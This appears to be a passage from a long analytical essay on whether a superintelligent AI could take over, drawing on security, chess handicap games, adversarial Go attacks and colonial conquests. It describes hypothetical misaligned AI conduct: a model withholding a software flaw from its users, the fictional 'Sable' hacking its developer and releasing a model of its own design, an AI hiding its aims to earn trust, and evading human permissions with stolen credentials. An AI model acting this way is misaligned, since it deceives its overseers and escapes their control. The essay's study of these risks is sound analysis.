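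The absence of a takeover is even weaker evidence about whether one would succeed, since there is no sign that Claude attempted one. A few quiet weeks would not rule out a hidden attempt either, because Sable spends months preparing before anyone notices anything wrong. Sable's silence about the proof raises a further difficulty, because an AI that cannot solve a problem looks the same from the outside as one that has decided not to.

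### Hacking, and who patches first

Testing slows hacking much less than it slows nanotechnology. An AI can often copy a program, look for flaws in the copy and try out an attack without touching the real system. So rapid progress in programming and mathematics should carry over to hacking better than to chemistry. The same skill helps defenders find and fix flaws in their own software.

Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography show that AI research can help both attack and defense. Lattice cryptography protects data with mathematical problems meant to be too hard even for quantum computers. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal Claude model. The Record (2026) reports that one describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's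 Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards, though they expect it to improve. NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in those standards. The attack needs a quantum computer, so the idea alone doesn't decrypt anything.

Whether better hacking favours attack or defence depends on who searches first and how well each side searches. Suppose defenders search a program for flaws and fix the ones they find, and then attackers look for the rest. If both sides have the same chance q of finding any particular flaw, the attackers can use that flaw with probability q(1 − q), because the defenders have to miss it and the attackers have to find it.

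| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance that attackers find at least one open flaw |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

The most dangerous stage is the middle one, when AI can find many security flaws but still misses more than a few. After that, better AI helps the defenders, as long as they have it too and use it first. If the attackers find 99% of flaws and the defenders only 50%, the attackers are practically certain to get in.

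The defenders also have to install their fixes, and the experiment bottleneck slows this down because somebody has to check that a fix doesn't break anything else. Hospitals, factories and power stations also can't restart their computers whenever they like. Finding flaws faster does little for defenders who are already behind on repairs. If both sides find 99% of flaws but the defenders fix only 80% of those they find in time, rather than all of them, the attackers' chance of finding an open flaw rises from 9% to 90%.

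A misaligned AI could upset this balance in a way that ordinary hackers cannot, because defenders might be using it to search for flaws. Suppose a company asks its best model to examine its software, and the model reports ninety-nine flaws but withholds the hundredth. The company would then be safer from every attacker except the model itself. A second AI from another developer might find the missing flaw, but only if it was about as capable and not misaligned in the same way. Sable does something worse when it breaks into its developer's network and replaces a smaller model with one of its own design, which the company then releases to the public.

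Hacking could give an AI stolen money and computing power, which are probably what it would need most at the start of a takeover attempt. But computers that are cut off from outside networks are much harder to reach, and even Sable fails to get into some military laboratories for this reason. Testing an AI's hacking on practice networks may also make the task look easier than it is if those networks have no staff who react when something seems wrong.

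Hacked machines also remain in other people's buildings. An AI that took over a chip factory's computers could ruin the chips or stop the production line in minutes. But to keep making chips, it would need the factory's engineers to continue working, or robots that could do their jobs.

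## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

An AI that could stop a chip factory but not keep one running would lack power, not intelligence. People who still expect a superintelligence to win usually assume that enough intelligence brings power. Their best evidence is the history of our species.

### The species argument

Humans decide what happens to chimpanzees and gorillas, although both are stronger than we are. Bostrom attributes this to our slightly larger set of mental abilities. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes intelligence as the "one trick" that let humans cure smallpox, tame fire and build airplanes. If a modest advantage gave us control over every other ape, a much larger one should give a superintelligence even more control over us.

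The claim that greater intelligence brings greater power generalises from a single case, humans, and other animals don't fit the pattern. Katja Grace (2022) points out in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that elephants do not rule gnats, and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling the environment. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, concludes that there is no general rule that the smarter animal wins, but that there seems to be a qualitative divide between humans and every other animal. There might be another such divide between humans and a superintelligence, but the post's author has seen no reason to be 90% confident of it.

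If power rises steadily with intelligence, it is hard to explain why elephants are intelligent but have little power. If power instead jumps at certain thresholds, the size of an AI's lead over humans matters less than whether the AI has crossed the next threshold. The ability to copy a trained mind in minutes is plausibly such a threshold, since no animal has ever had it.

### Davis's elephant

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raises the same problem in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book. He denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no such gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be to us as a human is to a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if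 it were more like an elephant to a mouse.

He is also unimpressed by speed, because a machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can if it has ten times as long.

In *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015), MIRI replied that no one in a conflict can safely wait. It said that an AI that thought a million times faster than a person could do about 2,700 years of intellectual work in a day. That is a far bigger gap than any between an elephant and a mouse. Evolution would also have had trouble producing such a mind, so we can learn little from its absence in nature. MIRI adds that an AI need not be all-powerful to defeat us, just as humans dominate chimpanzees without being all-powerful.

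The reply is convincing about the size of the gap but less convincing about what it would let the AI achieve. MIRI compares the AI to a person who travels back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who might well come to dominate that world. But this traveller arrives with the technology already made. Someone who brought only knowledge would have to find a patron, train blacksmiths and avoid being killed for sorcery. MIRI does concede that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, building it might slow the AI more than thinking would, and people would find the AI easier to monitor.

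### Why the cleverest people do not rule

Brilliant people rarely run countries. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, journalist Timothy B. Lee's review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book for Understanding AI, gives the example of the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Enrico Fermi worked on the atomic bomb and Alan Turing on German codes, but neither gained much political power. Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because the scientists' ideas were useless until a government enriched the uranium and intercepted the messages.

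Grace reports that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 more a year than people of average IQ, and that elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that nerds don't run the world. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of their book's online supplement, they explain that by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, not what separates nerds from jocks. This includes charisma, since it also comes from the brain. On their view, humans are so alike that we can learn very little about a much larger gap in intelligence by comparing people with each other.

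Grace doubts that human differences are so small. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while the gap between amateur play and random moves is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points. With a 2,000-point gap, the weaker player would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. So at least in chess, the range of human skill is a large part of the whole range of skill.

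However, we can't infer much about a superintelligence from the income figures, which come to about $200 to $620 a year for each IQ point. Bostrom once imagined an AI with an IQ of 6,455. At those rates, it would earn between $1.3 million and $3.9 million a year more than the average person. The calculation is absurd, and Bostrom's point was that we couldn't tell from such a score what the AI could do.

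Intelligence can also be necessary for power without being sufficient. One reader of *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Leaders also need charisma, ambition and a willingness to take risks, so the most powerful person will rarely be the most intelligent.

Besides, Turing never tried to take over Britain. The success conditional is about those who attempt a takeover, so the relevant evidence would be how brilliant people fare when they try to seize power, compared with less intelligent rivals. Roosevelt also had an advantage that future leaders may lack, because he could ask one physicist to check another's work. If an AI adviser out-thinks every human expert, a president could only ask another AI to check its advice.

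### A genius in the Stone Age

Human power may come mainly from shared knowledge and coordination rather than from individual brains. Grace compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary American of today. Fetching water could take up Alice's whole day, while Bob can have drinks shipped from overseas because he has inherited the discoveries made since her time, along with banks, instant messaging and other ways of coordinating with strangers.

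In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one participant objected that Stone Age humans had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Another agreed that intelligence made this possible but replied that human capabilities have grown enormously in the last 20,000 years without a matching change in intelligence.

If Grace is right, an AI twice as clever as anybody else could buy a larger share of the technology everyone already has, but would not get technology twice as good. Her example is the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. Expecting one slightly superhuman mind to produce better weapons by itself confuses a person with a society, an error that Grace puts at "a factor of about a hundred thousand".

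AIs could make up that factor by copying themselves. The 300 million copies Karnofsky estimates could staff 3,000 Manhattan Projects at once. They could also read most of what people have written. Grace guesses that AIs would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, so her objection may leave them in a stronger position than the usual argument does. AIs might lack the knowledge that people pick up by working alongside each other, or that is built into a factory's machines, but they could acquire much of it if people gave them similar jobs.

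The culture objection therefore works well against a single isolated AI but poorly against a large population of AIs. However, such a population needs an enormous number of computers, which belong to people or organizations.

### Power that people can withhold

Two people with the same knowledge can have very different amounts of power, depending on whether anyone employs them, listens to them or elects them president. Grace suggests that AIs might get none of these privileges. They might own no property and have no vote. Their owners would collect the money they earn and sell any discoveries they make, so the knowledge would spread through society instead of giving the AIs a private advantage.

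*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, another forum post, doubts that any individual has ever gained privileges as drastically and quickly as a takeover would require. It also argues that the comparison with chimpanzees is weakened because "keyholder power" hardly existed until humans created it. Early humans did not need a chimpanzee's permission to clear a forest, but an AI usually needs permission from a person, or from a system that a person controls, to spend money or enter a laboratory.

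An AI that lacks permission to do something can still use stolen credentials or act through a human. A bank's computer will accept a stolen password whether a person or an AI enters it. A human accomplice can own a company on the AI's behalf and sign its contracts. People might also grant an AI power willingly. Grace imagines persuasive AIs that win sympathy by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

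The real owner of stolen or borrowed privileges can cancel them, though. An AI with a stolen password has power only until somebody changes the password. To keep that power, the AI has to avoid discovery or gain control of whatever people could use against it, such as the police or the electricity supply.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that if AI gets its power from people, people should concentrate on controlling that supply. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and think it matters far more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge let them change the planet's climate, so in a sense they are already "superintelligent" by the standards of the past.

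Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control into two steps: growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to think the first step can't be prevented, so they work on alignment, hoping that even an enormously powerful AI would act in our interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing indefinitely, but they want to prevent that growth from bringing greater power.

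Engineers already know many ways to limit an AI's power. They can give it access only to what its current task requires, which security specialists call "least privilege". They can make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can test it before and after release, and simpler, more reliable AIs can monitor it. A major advantage of these methods is that nobody needs to know exactly how intelligent the AI is or what its goals are.

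Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI. They accept that machines easily beat us at chess, but say that few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. Where speed matters, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the parts that require it and keep control of the whole. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

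The evidence so far has not refuted either prediction, although the one about forecasting looks doubtful now that AI matches the best human forecasters. The experiment in which AI was better than professional canvassers at raising donations is not a clear counterexample to the other, because people often give to charity willingly.

Lee makes a similar point with chess. A person playing against a chess engine can run a copy of the same engine, play the moves it recommends and have an even chance. He therefore thinks the important question is whether the best AI will be far smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI".

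How much this helps depends on how far the second-best AI lags behind the best. With an adviser 100 Elo points weaker than the opposing engine, the human side would expect to score 36%, and with one 400 points weaker, only 9%. The human in this example also contributes nothing, because they play every move the engine recommends. That hands the game over to the engine, which is fine only if its goal is for them to win.

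### Competition and the temptation to hand over power

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that competition will lead people to give AI the power that safety requires them to withhold. They concede this for the strictest control, in which a person approves every action. They expect such approval to become a formality or to lose out to "a less safe solution".

The same pressure applies to milder forms of human control, and the reward for removing them grows as AI becomes faster and more capable. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check makes the company only 1.1 times as fast. If a better AI does the job in six minutes, skipping the check makes the company 11 times as fast.

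Companies are already delegating important work to AI. Anthropic, for example, lets Claude lead part of its AI research. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", which he finds more plausible than a single AI outthinking the world. Countries face similar pressure. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

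If people gave an AI power, that alone would not be a takeover attempt, because the AI would not have seized it. But it would make a later attempt much easier.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that dangerous races are an old problem and that regulation is a known remedy. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners all cut corners on safety until regulation penalised them for it. With self-driving cars, carelessness has been bad for business. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo moved ahead. They also expect companies to try out an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly would never be given more responsibility.

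In each of these cases, however, the danger was visible early. Boilers exploded and cars hit people, so customers and regulators knew which companies to avoid. A misaligned AI waiting for a better opportunity would cause no accidents. It would do excellent work and earn more responsibility, while the trial period eliminated its clumsier competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this kind of deception as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside an AI in a way that nobody can look inside a human employee, and that better AI will also be better at catching deception. Their case against takeover depends heavily on developers being able to catch it.

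They also leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This omission is reasonable in an essay about ordinary technology, but it leaves a large gap in an argument about takeover. Armies have the strongest reasons to remove human delays, and doing so would give AI power over weapons.

More facts about current AI may not settle the matter. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to identify the premises behind speakers' conclusions in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk mail, and thinks breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive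 lead. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. They agree about the current state of the technology, but not about how fast capabilities will arrive or whether people could recover from a failure.

### Checkpoints on the way to takeover

Another common argument is that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had made a series of mistakes. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, where they reconstruct it from popular books and articles. On this argument, people would have to build the superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, let it get access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to shut it down, and they could decide otherwise at each checkpoint.

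The psychologist Steven Pinker advises against building a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer." Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because it would need us as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether, if an AI tried to exterminate people, they wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Davis proposes an off switch that the machine cannot block, such as a hidden device that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade.

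Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, influence public opinion with persuasive content and hack into weapons facilities without anyone granting it access. It could become so embedded in power grids and banking that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. It could also keep backups in many places beyond the reach of Davis's grenade.

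This reply moves rather quickly from ability to access. A superintelligence by definition thinks far better than we do, but the builders of a weapons system decide whether it has any connection to the internet. The AI could use trading profits to pay technicians, but it would still need them. So dependence on people is a more serious obstacle than Swoboda and colleagues allow, at least until robots can do the work.

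But an AI's need for humans protects people less than Richards and his co-authors suggest. It gives the AI a reason to keep humans alive but not to leave them in charge, just as farmers control the cows they depend on.

The problem with the automation checkpoint is instead that nobody is in a position to stop there. Thousands of companies would each automate a little more every year, for their own reasons, and no one would be asked to approve the total. Passing this checkpoint would also weaken two of the others, because once the economy could run without people, the AI would no longer depend on them for resources and shutting it down would cost far more.

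Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Stopping there requires people to recognise a dangerous AI before it exists and agree not to build it. AI models have already surprised their developers with abilities nobody predicted. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined.

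### Channels and time

An AI needs some way to act on its thoughts. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for defining intelligence as both predicting the world and steering it, since a system can predict without steering. Google Maps predicts how long a journey will take but cannot clear the traffic. It does redirect traffic, though, despite having no body and no authority over drivers, because millions of them have found its directions useful and follow them.

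An AI could act through many such channels, including bank accounts, factory robots, laboratory orders and officials who follow its recommendations. Greater intelligence helps it find channels that people have overlooked and make better use of those it already has. An AI with no channels, such as one on a sealed computer whose output nobody reads, has no power, however intelligent it is. Least privilege aims to limit the number and scope of these channels, but competition tends to widen them.

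An intelligent agent needs time as well as tools to gain power. Our ancestors had hands and no overseer who could take away their tools, but they still took many thousands of years to dominate the planet. A much faster mind could shorten the thinking involved, but not the harvests, voyages and failed experiments. It could, however, read about the ones that people have recorded.

Suppose an AI starts with a millionth of the resources that humans control, and its resources double relative to ours at a steady rate. It needs about twenty doublings to catch up, which takes under two years if each doubling takes a month and about twenty years if each takes a year. In the slower case, people can stop it at any point before it catches up if they notice what is happening and still control the channels it depends on.

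## Winning from a weaker starting position: handicapped games and historical conquests

An AI with a millionth of humanity's resources would have to win its first contests from a much weaker position. Its chances would depend on how far skill can make up for having fewer resources. Chess players have long tested this by giving "odds", where the stronger player starts without some of their pieces. Ratings measure skill and the missing pieces can be counted, so chess is one of the few places where we can measure how much skill it takes to overcome a given disadvantage.

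### What a missing queen is worth

Under the Elo formula, every extra 400 points in the rating gap between two chess players who start with equal pieces makes the weaker player's odds about ten times worse. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal put his own rating at about 1100 and the engine Stockfish 14's at 3549. That 2,449-point gap gives him an expected score of about one in 1.3 million. He suspected that his real chance was even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

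He then played against Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. The last column of the table shows his win rates, converted into rating points with the same formula.

| Stockfish starts without | Games (approximate) | titotal's win rate | Value of the handicap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rook | 50 | 2% | 1,770 |
| Two bishops | 4 | 50% | 2,450 |
| A queen | 10 | 90% | 2,830 |

These figures are rough, since two wins in four games would fit a true win rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. But the extra queen clearly turned a hopeless contest into an easy one for a player who had never studied openings in any detail. titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and concluded that we shouldn't expect to win. titotal answers that an amateur can win with an extra queen.

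He won by trading pieces. Players count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a knight or bishop as 3 and a pawn as 1, so at queen odds he started with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. Even trades keep the 9-point gap but shrink both totals, so his relative advantage grows. Once all the knights and bishops are gone, he has 27 points against 18, or 50% more, and there are fewer pieces left to set traps with. An AI fighting an opponent with more resources would likewise have reason to avoid a war of attrition.

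The rook result seems odd, since a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. titotal explains that a rook spends the opening shut in a corner, so he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and he had lost most of his lead by the time he could use the extra rook. Much of humanity's strength might be like that rook; a navy, for example, is of little use against an AI that is copying itself between rented servers.

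Extra material also helps strong players more than weak ones. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster), about 600 to a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even when his father started without a queen. Nobody has practice fighting a superintelligence, so it is unclear whether humanity would use its starting advantage well.

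### Engines trained to play from behind

Strong players once needed a much smaller handicap than a queen to beat an engine. In April 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo by five games to one, with Komodo starting each game without a knight. Doggers reports in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that the games allowed 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. In *Knight Slays Dragon*, Smerdon puts the rating gap at 900 points, which means he would score about half a point in a hundred games on equal terms. He blundered away his extra piece in the first game. After that he made simplifying the position his priority, even giving up a pawn to trade queens, and chose openings that locked the centre.

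About three quarters of the people who made predictions had expected the engine to win, and very few had expected a close match. Smerdon suspects that when people have to weigh two overwhelming but opposite advantages, they consider only one. People arguing about AI takeover seem prone to the same mistake, with some considering only the AI's intelligence and others only who owns the power stations.

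Komodo's successor lost three more knight-odds matches to grandmasters in 2021 and 2022, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM David Navara* (2024). At that point it was reasonable to think that a knight was too large a handicap for an engine to overcome against a grandmaster. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly estimated that losing a queen, at 200 rating points per pawn, would reduce AlphaZero's rating from about 3500 to about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily.

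However, the engines had been playing in a way poorly suited to beating people from behind. Kaufman explains in TalkChess' *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) that when an engine is far behind, searching deeper only leads it to rate every move as losing. It then picks the move that would hold out longest against another engine, which is rarely the move most likely to fool a person.

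Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project whose engine learns by playing. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how the developers retrained it on games in which it gave knight odds to a program that imitates strong human play. The new version avoids trades and keeps the position complicated. The developers settled on a search of only about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, which takes roughly a second, and 800 at queen odds.

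The retraining made a large difference. The results below come from Marcogio9; Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025); the TalkChess discussion of the Benjamin match; TalkChess' *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025); and Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). Times are for the human player, in minutes plus seconds per move.

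| Opponent | Leela starts without | Time | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 (before retraining) | Knight | 3 + 2 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Lenderman, 2024 | Knight | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| Liang, December 2024 | Knight | 3 + 2 | 6, 4, 0 |
| Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60 + 30 | 1, 5, 2 |
| Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3 + 2 | 8, 1, 0 |
| Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3 + 2 | 13, 2, 1 |
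| Nakamura, mid-2025 | Rook | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 |

All the named opponents are grandmasters. Fabiano Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost, and Hikaru Nakamura is one of the best fast players alive. The match with Aleksandr Lenderman was unofficial, but it is the most informative comparison because he had the same amount of time and the same extra knight as Smerdon.

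In March 2026 Kaufman tried a bigger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), a $300 prize would go to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. At first, players had three minutes for the whole game. After 300 games Leela had scored over 86%, mostly against international masters, and Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz (games of a few minutes), won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14, after losing more than he won on his first day. Ignoring draws, a player with an even chance in each game would do that well about one time in five, so Xiong may not be much better than Leela even at these odds. The runner-up scored 25 to 32, and nobody else was close.

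According to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needs a rating of around 2400, nearly international master level, to break even at blitz against an engine that starts without its queen. That is about 900 points above the estimated rating of AlphaZero without its queen.

So titotal's experiment measured how well Stockfish plays without a queen, and a machine can play far better than that without one. A human win at some handicap is evidence about the opponent that lost, and a better-prepared opponent may win with fewer pieces. The same caution applies to any claim that humanity's head start is too large for an AI to overcome. Leela prepared largely by practicing against a model of human mistakes. An AI that talks with millions of people every day would have plenty of material for such a model, though little of it would show how people behave in a war.

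### Longer games and self-selected players

Blitz exaggerates the machine's advantage. One critic in TalkChess' *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) objected that fast games prove nothing because people far too easily overlook something. Kaufman replied that strong players rarely agree to long games for modest prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in long games. He accepted that the bot would perform several hundred points lower at long time controls.

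The Jerusalem tournament supports that figure. At rook odds, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 in blitz against top-50 players, but at 2321 when its opponents had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates from these games that an evenly matched opponent in a long game would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. If that is right, a 2800-rated player with an extra knight and plenty of time should score about 76%. Given an extra piece and enough time, the best humans can still beat the best machine, but they have to play very accurately. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97%, and some players lost with accuracy scores above 90%.

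In a takeover attempt, the time people have to respond would depend partly on the AI. A conflict lasting months, with time for governments to consult experts and correct their mistakes, would resemble the Jerusalem games. If the AI could take the decisive steps in an afternoon, the conflict would be more like blitz chess for its opponents. Leela's opponents also had far more thinking time than Leela did, but an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would have that advantage itself.

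The players are not a random sample either. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which plots results from a large number of online games, suggests several reasons why the statistics overstate the bot's strength. Once people win regularly, they stop playing or move to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing often carry on. Players also tend to copy Leela's quick pace, and they may resign early because a rematch is always available. The bias partly works the other way in the prize challenge, since only strong players could enter and they could practise first. One grandmaster played well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before he won any, whereas humanity might not get a second attempt against a superintelligent AI.

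Skill can make up for a lot of missing material, but even the best chess engine will lose if the handicap is large enough. One reader of the same post, who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess in his life, beat Leela after about forty minutes of trying when it started without its bishops and knights. An engine with only its king cannot win at all, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

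### How amateurs beat a superhuman Go program

In chess, the weaker player needs extra pieces to have a chance. But in Go, a board game about surrounding territory with stones, people have beaten superhuman programs from an equal start, and even after giving the program a head start.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could consult a copy of KataGo's network to see how KataGo would respond to any position. It won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

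The adversary is bad at Go. *Human games*, the researchers' collection of game records, includes two games in which Tony Wang, a novice, beat it comfortably. The adversary beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones that KataGo does not detect is in danger. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, sometimes until one move before.

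People can learn the trick by studying the adversary's games. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, did this and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* gives his score in one series as 14 wins in 15 games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

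KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved program, using a slightly different ring. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences.

The first defence was more of the same training. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another adversary beat an earlier version with an unrelated trick. In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other over nine rounds. The final KataGo could defeat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of its games when KataGo searched only moderately. For the third defence,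 the team built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, but it was vulnerable to the rings too.

None of the defences removed the vulnerability, though they made it smaller and harder to find. The latest version of KataGo that Tseng and colleagues tested is from May 2024, so KataGo may have improved since.

This is good evidence against treating a superhuman player as unbeatable. It also supports titotal's suggestion that people might defeat a very intelligent rogue AI with the help of a less intelligent one they can control. The developer of a rogue AI might well have a copy of it to practise against, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

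But the attack depended on conditions that might not hold in a takeover. KataGo's network stayed the same while the adversary played it repeatedly, and it could not change its strategy after a strange defeat. Nobody seems to have exploited the weakness in the three years before a program was used to search for it. An AI attempting a takeover would have good reason to search for its own blind spots first, and Tseng and colleagues' results suggest only that it would have trouble removing them all. Its copies would also share its blind spots, so one discovery could work against all of them.

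### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some small forces have beaten enormous ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three conquests to argue that a group with a tiny share of the world's resources can sometimes quickly seize a large part of the world, even if its technology and cunning are only moderately better than its opponents'.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in the capital, was driven out with heavy losses, and returned and captured the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he seized the Inca emperor in 1532, in an empire of perhaps ten million people. Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511 with one or two thousand men each time, which gave Portugal, a small and distant kingdom, control of some of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean.

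These men were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. Kokotajlo argues that they did not need to be, so an AI may not need a large advantage in intelligence either. They also succeeded despite depending on their victims for food and porters, much as an AI would depend on humans for electricity.

The most common objection is that disease explains these victories. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many people, including the emperor who had succeeded Cortés' hostage. An epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler whose death set off a civil war just before Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Afonso's victories are harder to explain this way, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had lived with the same diseases as Europeans for centuries. But Afonso won ports and sea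 lanes without conquering the great states inland, and he failed to take Aden.

The Spaniards also had many local allies. At the final siege of the Aztec capital, about a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated Aztec rule. Pizarro found supporters among the losing side in the Inca civil war. Seen this way, Cortés joined a war between local powers, tipped the balance, and ended up ruling both sides, rather than defeating an empire with only 500 men.

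This makes the case a weaker example of a few people overpowering millions, but a better model of how an AI might win. An AI would also find a world full of rivalries. If two countries each feared that the other would get ahead, either might give an AI weapons and authority that nobody would grant it in peacetime, much as the Tlaxcalans found the Spaniards useful against an existing enemy. Unlike the Tlaxcalans, we have had decades of warnings about the newcomer, but a country losing a war may ignore them.

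A more serious weakness is that Kokotajlo chose three successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men and similar ambitions, and only four of them reached Mexico. Three victories are enough to show that such conquests can happen, which is all that Kokotajlo claims. To know how often such attempts succeed, we would have to count the failures too, including expeditions that left no survivors to write about them. Spain could also send another expedition when one failed, while a defeated AI might have no successor to try again.

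### Where the world differs from a board game

titotal lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things missing from chess, and thinks that all of them favour the more intelligent side. This seems right for technology. The closest equivalent in chess is a pawn that reaches the far end of the board and becomes a queen, which the opponent can see coming, but an AI might finish a new weapon before its opponents know about it.

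An AI could hide its plans and its copies, but people can also keep secrets from an AI, especially if they write them on paper. Leela can see all of its opponent's chess pieces, whereas an AI attempting a takeover might not know which of its computers were under surveillance, or whether the engineer helping it had gone to the police.

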